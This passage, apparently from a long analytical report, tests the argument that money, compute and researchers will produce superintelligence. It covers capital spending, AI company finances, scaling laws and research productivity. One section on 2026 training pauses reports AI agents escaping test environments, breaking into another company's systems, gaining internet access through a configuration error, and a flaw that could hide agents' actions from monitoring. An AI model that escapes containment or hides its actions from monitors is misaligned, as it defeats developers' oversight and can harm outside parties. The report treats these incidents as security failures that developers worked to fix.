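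Measuring human performance can be a bigger obstacle than the number of tasks. Evaluators can hire the best experts in a field for a day, but the test that Genewein and colleagues describe would need 20,000 of them to work for ten years without anything invented since 2010, so nobody will ever run it. Unsolved problems are a partial substitute. If mathematicians worked on a problem for decades before 2010 without success, an AI system that solves it has outperformed a research field at one task. Genewein and colleagues list several recent claims of this kind, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and candidate refutations of a well-known conjecture in computer science. These are far from a random sample of tasks, because mathematicians can check proofs, and computers can check some of these proofs too. There is no comparable way to check whether a machine would run a hospital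 better than the thousands of people who run one now.

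## How much money, computing power and talent is committed, and what could cut it off

The second premise of the argument from money and talent is that the inputs are very large and will last. Their size is much easier to establish than their durability. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and plan to spend well over $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres. Their executives rarely present this spending as a bet on superintelligence. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how often the word comes up in the companies' quarterly results, and found no uses by Amazon or Google for the third quarter of 2026.

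### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, in this case chips, servers and the buildings that house them. Google put about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest into data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. Fitzgerald compared the four companies' 2026 spending plans as they stood at the start of the year with their plans at the end of October.

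| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion between July and October, but only because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Executives have told investors to expect more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars.

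These figures cover a lot besides frontier AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company invested in the third quarter, and the rest includes spending on warehouses. Data centres also run search engines, advertising systems and other companies' ordinary software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rents chips from Google and Amazon, so adding its computing bill to their capital expenditure counts the same machines twice.

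### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and lose

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) puts its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of the first half of 2025. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports another $16.96 billion in revenue for the third quarter. Half-year and quarterly figures are usually unaudited, though a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus.

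The same filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, most of which was a non-cash accounting charge. Investors had lent Anthropic money under agreements that let them convert the loans into shares. Those agreements became more valuable as the company's valuation rose, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record $72.4 billion of that increase as a loss. Its operating loss, which excludes such charges, was $693 million, and it made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter.

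OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, so outsiders rely on leaks. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited statement for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures as revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, almost half of which went to Microsoft.

OpenAI's 2026 figures are unaudited. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and the operating loss at $10.9 billion. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) put the loss at about $13.5 billion when employees' pay in shares is included.

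Press reports often use annualised revenue instead, which scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a full year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Axios had reported almost $70 billion in September. At least one of these figures must be wrong or include something the other leaves out, and neither is reliable enough to support a forecast.

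Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT was "printing money hand over fist", and cited a projection that it would bring in $12.7 billion that year. The projection was about right, and people were paying for AI on a scale not seen before the earlier AI winters, as they had said. But they were wrong to suggest that this income already covered OpenAI's costs, which turned out to be 2.6 times its revenue.

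### New laboratories and expensive researchers

The companies that aim at superintelligence most directly have much less money. The 29 neolabs that The Economist counted raised a combined $23 billion over two years, about 3% of what the four large companies plan to invest in 2026 alone. Singh reports that less than 35% of them had released a commercial product and just over half had published any code. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product for sale, has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. That is more than a third of The Economist's total, if the total includes all of it.

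Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, about five months after its incorporation, in the largest first funding round in European history. The round valued the company at $5 billion. Ineffable later hired six people as cofounders. Four came from Google DeepMind, and three of the four had worked with David Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 system that could beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II. Kahn describes them as part of a wave of departures that has made DeepMind look as if it is struggling.

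A researcher who moves from DeepMind to Ineffable doesn't add to the number of AI researchers, but may start working on a different approach. Experienced people seem to be in short supply, judging by their pay. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Some of the extra money in the field must therefore be raising the pay of people who would have worked on AI anyway. These salaries will also attract newcomers, but training them takes years.

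Developers seldom publish how many researchers they employ, so outsiders know far less about the workforce than about the spending. Estimates of employees' wealth give a rough idea of headcount at one company, Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate by the research firm Sacra that about 2,800 Anthropic employees could hold at least $1 million each in shares. That group includes lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers, but the estimate still suggests that a leading developer's research staff is in the hundreds or low thousands, which is few people for the amount of money involved.

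Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 of the employees could hold at least $100 million each. People with that much money don't need a salary, so some may retire or spend their time giving it away, while others may start their own laboratories. Their decision to stay now depends mostly on whether they still believe in the project, so after a scandal or a safety scare, a developer could lose its best people faster than an ordinary company would.

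### How much of the compute goes into research

Anthropic's IPO filing allows a rough split between the compute that serves customers and the compute that goes into building better models. The company's bill for compute and infrastructure was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides this into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, at most $640 million for free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The last two figures are estimates, because Anthropic runs all its chips as a shared pool and doesn't say how it divides them. The $5.93 billion is 66% of the bill, but it includes employees' use of Claude for routine work, so the research share is somewhat lower.

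Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, found a similar split at OpenAI two years earlier. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research compute went to experiments, unreleased models and other preparatory work, rather than to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

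In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year on compute for research and internal use, less than 2% of the four large companies' $725 billion in capital expenditure. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic pays for compute as it uses it, while the four companies are buying machines that last for years. Other developers also do research, and OpenAI probably spends more than Anthropic. Even so, the $725 billion figure probably overstates the size of the effort to build superintelligence several times over.

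The split also matters for whether the effort will last. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and partners' fees. Spending on research turns that surplus into a loss. If investors lost interest, Anthropic could stop training new models and run the existing ones at a profit. A company that did this alone would soon lose customers to rivals with better models. But if funding ran out for everyone, all of them could cut research together, so the AI business could survive a crash that stopped most of the work on superintelligence.

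### The growth of training runs and clusters

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown four to five times a year since 2010. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is 25 times as much in 28 months, or about four times as much each year. Individual developers don't always follow the trend. Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because putting more into the later stages of training had become a more efficient way to improve a model.

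Training runs of this size need a cluster, a large group of chips that work together on one model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the computing power of the leading clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their cost and electricity demand had each doubled roughly every year. The largest cluster in the data, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. If those trends continued, the leading cluster in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

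Training runs have grown faster than clusters partly because developers train each model for longer. Training times can't keep increasing for many years, since a model that takes two years to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

### Growing 2.5 times a year

Spending has grown almost as fast. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Spending of a few million dollars can grow at that rate for a long time before anyone outside the industry notices. That rate is much harder to sustain from about $725 billion, the total that the four large companies plan to invest in 2026.

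| Year | If it grows 2.5 times a year | If it grows 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | $725 billion |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2028 | $4.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 2029 | $11.3 trillion | $3.0 trillion |

The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, so in the faster case four companies would be investing almost a tenth of it in 2029. Another year at that rate would bring their investment to $28 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States. The slower rate comes from a Bank of America estimate, reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), that large data-centre operators could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Even the slower rate is very fast, only a little below the roughly 1.8-fold growth from 2025 to 2026.

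Developers can, for a while, increase the compute in their largest training runs faster than they increase total spending, because chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year and a company can give research a larger share of its machines. But if research already takes two-thirds of a developer's compute, raising that to 100% gives a one-time increase of 50% and leaves no compute for customers. Growth in training compute will therefore probably slow before 2030, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster than it does today.

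Even if capital expenditure stopped growing and stayed at $725 billion a year, companies would still add more chips each year than they owned a few years ago, and researchers would still have far more to work with than the people who built GPT-4. The premise that the inputs will last therefore doesn't depend on exponential growth, although forecasts that extend the capability trend of the last few years usually do.

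### Investor patience and cash burn

Large technology companies used to pay for their data centres easily out of profits, but this is becoming harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from their business after capital expenditure, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, 70% less than in the previous year. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

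The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. In the first nine months of 2026, the four and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds, according to LaC News24. Bank of America expects the large operators to have negative cash flow of about $163 billion in 2027. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta is also trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares.

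Investors have started to object. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value on 29 October, the day after it reported its results. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) says one reason is that AI is damaging the businesses that pay for it. Google earns less from a query in its AI search mode than from an ordinary search, and its advertising sales grew at their slowest rate in five quarters. But its cloud division more than doubled its sales, and Microsoft's cloud business grew by 48%. Customers want the computing power, but shareholders are unsure whether the returns will justify the price.

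OpenAI is in a weaker position because it has no older business to fall back on. According to The Information, whose report Dina summarises, it expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026) says OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The plan depends on revenue tripling next year to $105 billion, but annualised revenue has been flat for the past two months.

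OpenAI has had trouble raising money. In *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, Deutscher (2026) described apparent progress in early November, but a month later OpenAI was still trying to complete a reduced $20 billion round and had given investors more time. Even the full $20 billion would cover only six months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027.

Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion, the largest on record by size of the initial offering. It sold more shares than planned, at a price above its original range. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each. Both sell computing hardware or services that Anthropic needs, so Anthropic will pay some of the money back to its investors for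 chips. This makes the funding less independent than it looks, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic and these investors at the same time.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it may now have well over $200 billion. It needs much of that money for compute. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's published compute deals at roughly $800 billion between 2026 and 2036, and estimates that the five largest will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year.

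Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has committed to buying computing power for years, while its customers can leave whenever they like. Anthropic can cancel some deals, including one for up to $120 billion with Musk's SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it can't easily get out of most of the others. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported that an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus put expected compute spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

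Contracts like these make the supply of compute more durable in normal times, but they also make bankruptcy more likely in bad times. Anthropic's other shareholders couldn't order it to spend less, because a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They could sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money.

Private funding protects the field if a government loses patience, but private investors can also withdraw together. They did this to telecommunications companies after 2000. Many firms that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, though later owners used the cable. Chips wear out and become obsolete much sooner than cable, but a crash in 2027 would leave behind millions of them at low prices, along with buildings, power connections and trained people. The crash could still delay superintelligence by years.

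### Electricity

AI chips are becoming more efficient, but training compute has been growing faster. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an improvement of 40% a year in the energy efficiency of leading hardware. If the compute used in the largest training run quadruples in a year while efficiency improves by 40%, the run still needs about 2.9 times as much energy as the year before. The brain needs little power, but that doesn't show how soon engineers will learn to build anything as efficient.

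Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs between $50 billion and $60 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $725 billion would pay for about 15 gigawatts of new capacity. The $11.3 trillion in the fast scenario would pay for about 226 gigawatts in a single year, almost half of average US electricity consumption. Nobody builds power stations and transmission lines nearly that fast, so a shortage of electricity would stop this scenario even if investors were willing to pay for it.

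The smaller build-out is feasible but contentious. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity transmission between American states, ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but is still working out what to do about capacity it leases. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Many winners of state elections had promised to act on data centres. Even if governments don't fund frontier AI, they can withhold the permits and power connections it needs.

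In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI compared the limits that power, chips, data and signal delays between chips place on training runs. It judged that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Power and chip production were the tightest limits. This is a good reason to doubt that electricity will stop training runs from growing in the next year or two. The estimate covers what engineers could build and assumes that somebody is willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars.

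### Logic and memory chips

An AI system needs logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and memory chips, which hold the model's parameters close enough for the logic chips to read them quickly. Developers can choose between several designs of logic chip. Anthropic uses chips designed by Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, so trouble at one designer wouldn't stop its work.

Further up the supply chain, there are fewer suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off new chips for every Western developer, and other factories would need years to replace the lost production. Such a cutoff is the least likely of the limits to take effect in any given year, but it would probably do the most damage.

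More ordinary shortages are already slowing developers down. Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead of need. Producers respond to such demand. SK Hynix, for example, raised $26.5 billion in a share offering in July, and TSMC and Micron both bought shares in Anthropic, which gives them a further interest in keeping it supplied. But new factories take years to build, so the supply of chips for 2027 is limited no matter how much developers spend.

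Export controls mainly affect who gets the chips. By May 2026 the United States had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia later halted shipments of the approved model. Both parties in Congress support tighter rules, which would slow Chinese developers and leave more chips for everyone else, so the total number of chips worldwide might hardly change.

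### Training data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. If the trends at the time continued, developers would use all of it in a single training run between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun.

Running out of text would not end training. Developers can use images, video and private documents, repeat the same text a few times, or have models generate practice material. They also increasingly rely on reinforcement learning with tasks that a computer can mark. This method works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It is harder to apply to tasks such as managing people, where good results take years to appear and people disagree about what counts as good.

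Of all the limits, data depends most on new ideas and least on money. People learn from less data than AI systems do, so a more data-efficient method is possible, but researchers may not find it soon. If reinforcement learning spreads from programming to most other work, data will hardly matter as a limit. If it doesn't, developers could have plenty of money and electricity and still get uneven systems that are brilliant only at tasks they can practise.

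### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also decide to stop. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, both times after AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, had escaped environments meant to contain them. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

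In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training them on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The September pause changed how OpenAI works. The company barred models in training from the internet and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which revealed previously unknown flaws. It has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times'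 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the repairs.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had suspended some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

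These pauses show that developers will accept some delay for security, and that a serious incident can interrupt the work without warning. But the pauses were short, and the companies came out of them better prepared to train the next model. Eleven days is about 3% of a year, so two or three similar incidents a year would barely affect a forecast, though the lost time would add up if they happened every month.

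In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may cause individual delays when they find a problem, but they don't limit a company's spending or the size of the models it trains. The other two proposals could set such limits, but both still depend on agreement.

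Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone. In it, Anthropic tells investors that its business plan depends on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company that believes this has a strong reason to restart quickly after any pause, however worried its leaders are. The same belief could make a joint slowdown attractive, since each company would give up less if the others stopped too. Few companies can afford frontier training, which makes such an agreement easier to reach than in most industries. But a newcomer with enough chips could undermine it, and antitrust law makes American companies cautious about agreeing to hold back their products without the government's involvement.

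## How money and researchers produce more capable systems

The third premise of the argument from money and talent is that these inputs make AI systems more capable. Money buys chips, which let developers train larger models and run them for longer. It also pays researchers to find methods that get more out of each chip.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the arithmetic, a developer with the same chips triples its effective compute.

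Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, close to the four- to fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured in the largest training runs, so that part of the estimate looks sound. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a lower figure of 1.3 for the yearly growth in computing power per dollar, which would make the product 9.75, still close to 10.

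Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews published figures from 1.5 to 10 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates 6 times, with a range from 1 to 50. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have put it at 16 to 60 times. The table keeps Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and investment and changes only the figure for algorithmic progress.

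| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | 1 | 3.75 | 53 |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3 | 11 | 1,400 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 | 23 | 11,000 |
| Highest in Cunningham and colleagues' review | 10 | 38 | 53,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lowest | 16 | 60 | 216,000 |
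| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50 | 188 | 6.6 million |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, highest | 60 | 225 | 11 million |

After three years, the two ends of Ho and colleagues' range differ by a factor of 125,000. People who agree about hardware and spending can therefore still disagree enormously about effective compute.

The range is so wide because it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They also had to estimate how much extra compute increases capability when the algorithms stay the same. Only three families of models had enough data for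 this, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The data from two families implied that algorithms improve by a factor of four or five a year, and the data from the third implied a factor of about 20. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

Different estimates may also measure different things. A developer can cheaply match an older frontier model by training a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models. An estimate that includes them will probably be higher, but it will partly measure how fast other developers catch up with the frontier, and they can catch up much faster than the frontier advances.

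Algorithmic efficiency may also vary too much with scale to be treated as one number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements are worth much more at large scale. They compared modern methods with the LSTM, the design that language models used before the transformer. For models about as good as a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, a tiny amount, all the innovations they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9 times. When they accounted for large-scale training, they estimated a gain of about 3,360 times. A developer that stopped building larger models would therefore miss part of the benefit of better algorithms, so the factors in the multiplication aren't independent.

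### What ten times more compute buys

For pre-training, the text-prediction stage, researchers have formulas that relate compute to performance. They measure performance by the loss. This is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute C:

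L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant. Using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Kaplan's group advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase the size of the model and the amount of data equally. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and beat one four times as large that had used the same compute. They also gave a formula with a floor:

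L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, because a writer's choice of words is not fully predictable. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute is enough to train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens, which lowers the loss to 1.86. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.81. The first of these steps raises the typical (geometric average) probability of the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%. Epoch AI later refitted the formula and got somewhat different constants, but each tenfold increase in compute still lowers the loss by less than the one before.

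These small differences can correspond to large differences in what a model can do. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 points by their central estimate. That is roughly the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97). The frontier has risen by about 0.55 points a year. Better algorithms account for about 0.30 points of this, and growth in compute accounts for most of the rest.

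On this scale, capability rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold, so steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying. If developers add the same number of chips every year, which is already very expensive, compute contributes less each year.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The formulas from 2020 and 2022 describe only pre-training, which now takes a smaller share of the compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages such as reinforcement learning have started to match and overtake pre-training in compute use. Developers also let models work for longer on each question, using what researchers call inference-time or test-time compute. When OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily as the company multiplied the compute used for either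 reinforcement learning or answering questions.

Ho and colleagues' scores show how much this mattered. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it was released in February 2025, scores 2.09, while the older and much smaller o1-mini scores 2.16 at its highest reasoning setting. After October 2024, every model in their data that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

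Outsiders know much less about how far these methods will scale. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning are largely unpublished. One exception is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), for which Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve whose ceiling depended on the training method. If frontier models behave the same way, more compute will bring performance closer to the ceiling, but only a better method will raise it.

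A developer pays to train a model once but pays for its thinking time on every question. The developer can shift some of that recurring cost into training by letting a model work on problems for a long time, keeping the best answers, and training the next model to produce them quickly. AlphaZero improved at Go in much the same way. Like other reinforcement learning, this method works best where answers are easy to check.

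### From lower loss to new abilities

A developer who could forecast the loss accurately still wouldn't know which abilities the next model will have. The loss is an average over all the text in a test, most of which is common words and familiar phrases. A skill that affects one token in a million, such as spotting a flaw in a proof, can improve greatly without visibly changing the average.

Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the job about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). At 99% a step, it will finish about 61% of the time. If a test records only whether the model finishes, the ability will seem to appear suddenly, even though per-step accuracy improved smoothly. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least some sudden jumps in AI abilities come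 from this kind of scoring.

Models with similar overall capability can also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its general score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had optimised for different skills. Spending on one kind of training improves some abilities more than others, so a higher overall score does not guarantee the breadth that superintelligence requires.

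### The research production function

Economists describe the search for better algorithms with a research production function. The version in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, can be written as:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency.
- R is research input. In the simplest version, this is the number of researchers.
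- λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.
- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, and research input and algorithmic efficiency are both tripling every year, roughly as Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years. Tripling research input exactly makes up for ideas becoming three times as hard to find, so the growth rate stays the same. If research input then stops growing, algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.2 in the fifth. After five years, algorithms are 6.5 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 243 times if research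 input had kept tripling.

Growth in A slows in this example even though the number of researchers does not fall, because they add the same amount each year and that amount is a shrinking proportion of A. In the formula, a steady growth rate requires research input to keep growing, for any value of λ and any β above zero.

Research input has been growing fast. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, a developer with 2,000 researchers would need about 129,000 after five years, and it would run out of qualified people well before then. Unless AI systems do much of the research themselves, growth in research input will have to slow, and algorithmic progress will slow with it.

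The return on research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. Tadepalli collects published central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. At 0.83, doubling research makes algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient; at 1.89, about 3.7 times. Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07, with a wide 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

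This also weakens some forecasts of effective compute. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if investment slowed, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, or about a millionfold in ten years. But less investment would probably also mean fewer new researchers and fewer chips for experiments. If research input were frozen, as in the example above, algorithms would become 12 times as efficient in ten years, compared with 59,000 times if their efficiency tripled every year.

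### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied this problem in older industries. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. They estimated that maintaining that pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher also fell in other fields they studied, including agriculture.

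As ideas got harder to find, the chip industry kept up its progress for more than 40 years by employing about 7% more researchers each year. If staff growth drives AI progress, AI developers have recently had to more than double their staff every year to keep up their pace. They are progressing much faster than chipmakers did, but they can't keep hiring at that rate for 40 years. The chip industry is therefore good evidence that well-funded research can continue for a long time as ideas get harder to find, but poor evidence that it can continue at the speed of the last few years.

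### Whether compute can replace researchers

Developers need both researchers and compute to find better algorithms, since somebody has to think of an experiment and a computer has to run it. A shortage of researchers is less serious if compute can replace them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether it can, using companies' spending on each. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can replace researchers with compute should have shifted its spending towards compute.

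They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company's compute per researcher rises when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 means that compute and researchers are substitutes, while one below 1 means that they are complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other.

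The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company will use about six times as much compute per researcher. The second model accounted for the growth of frontier models, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive each year. It gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, hiring more researchers would not speed up progress unless the company also ran more experiments.

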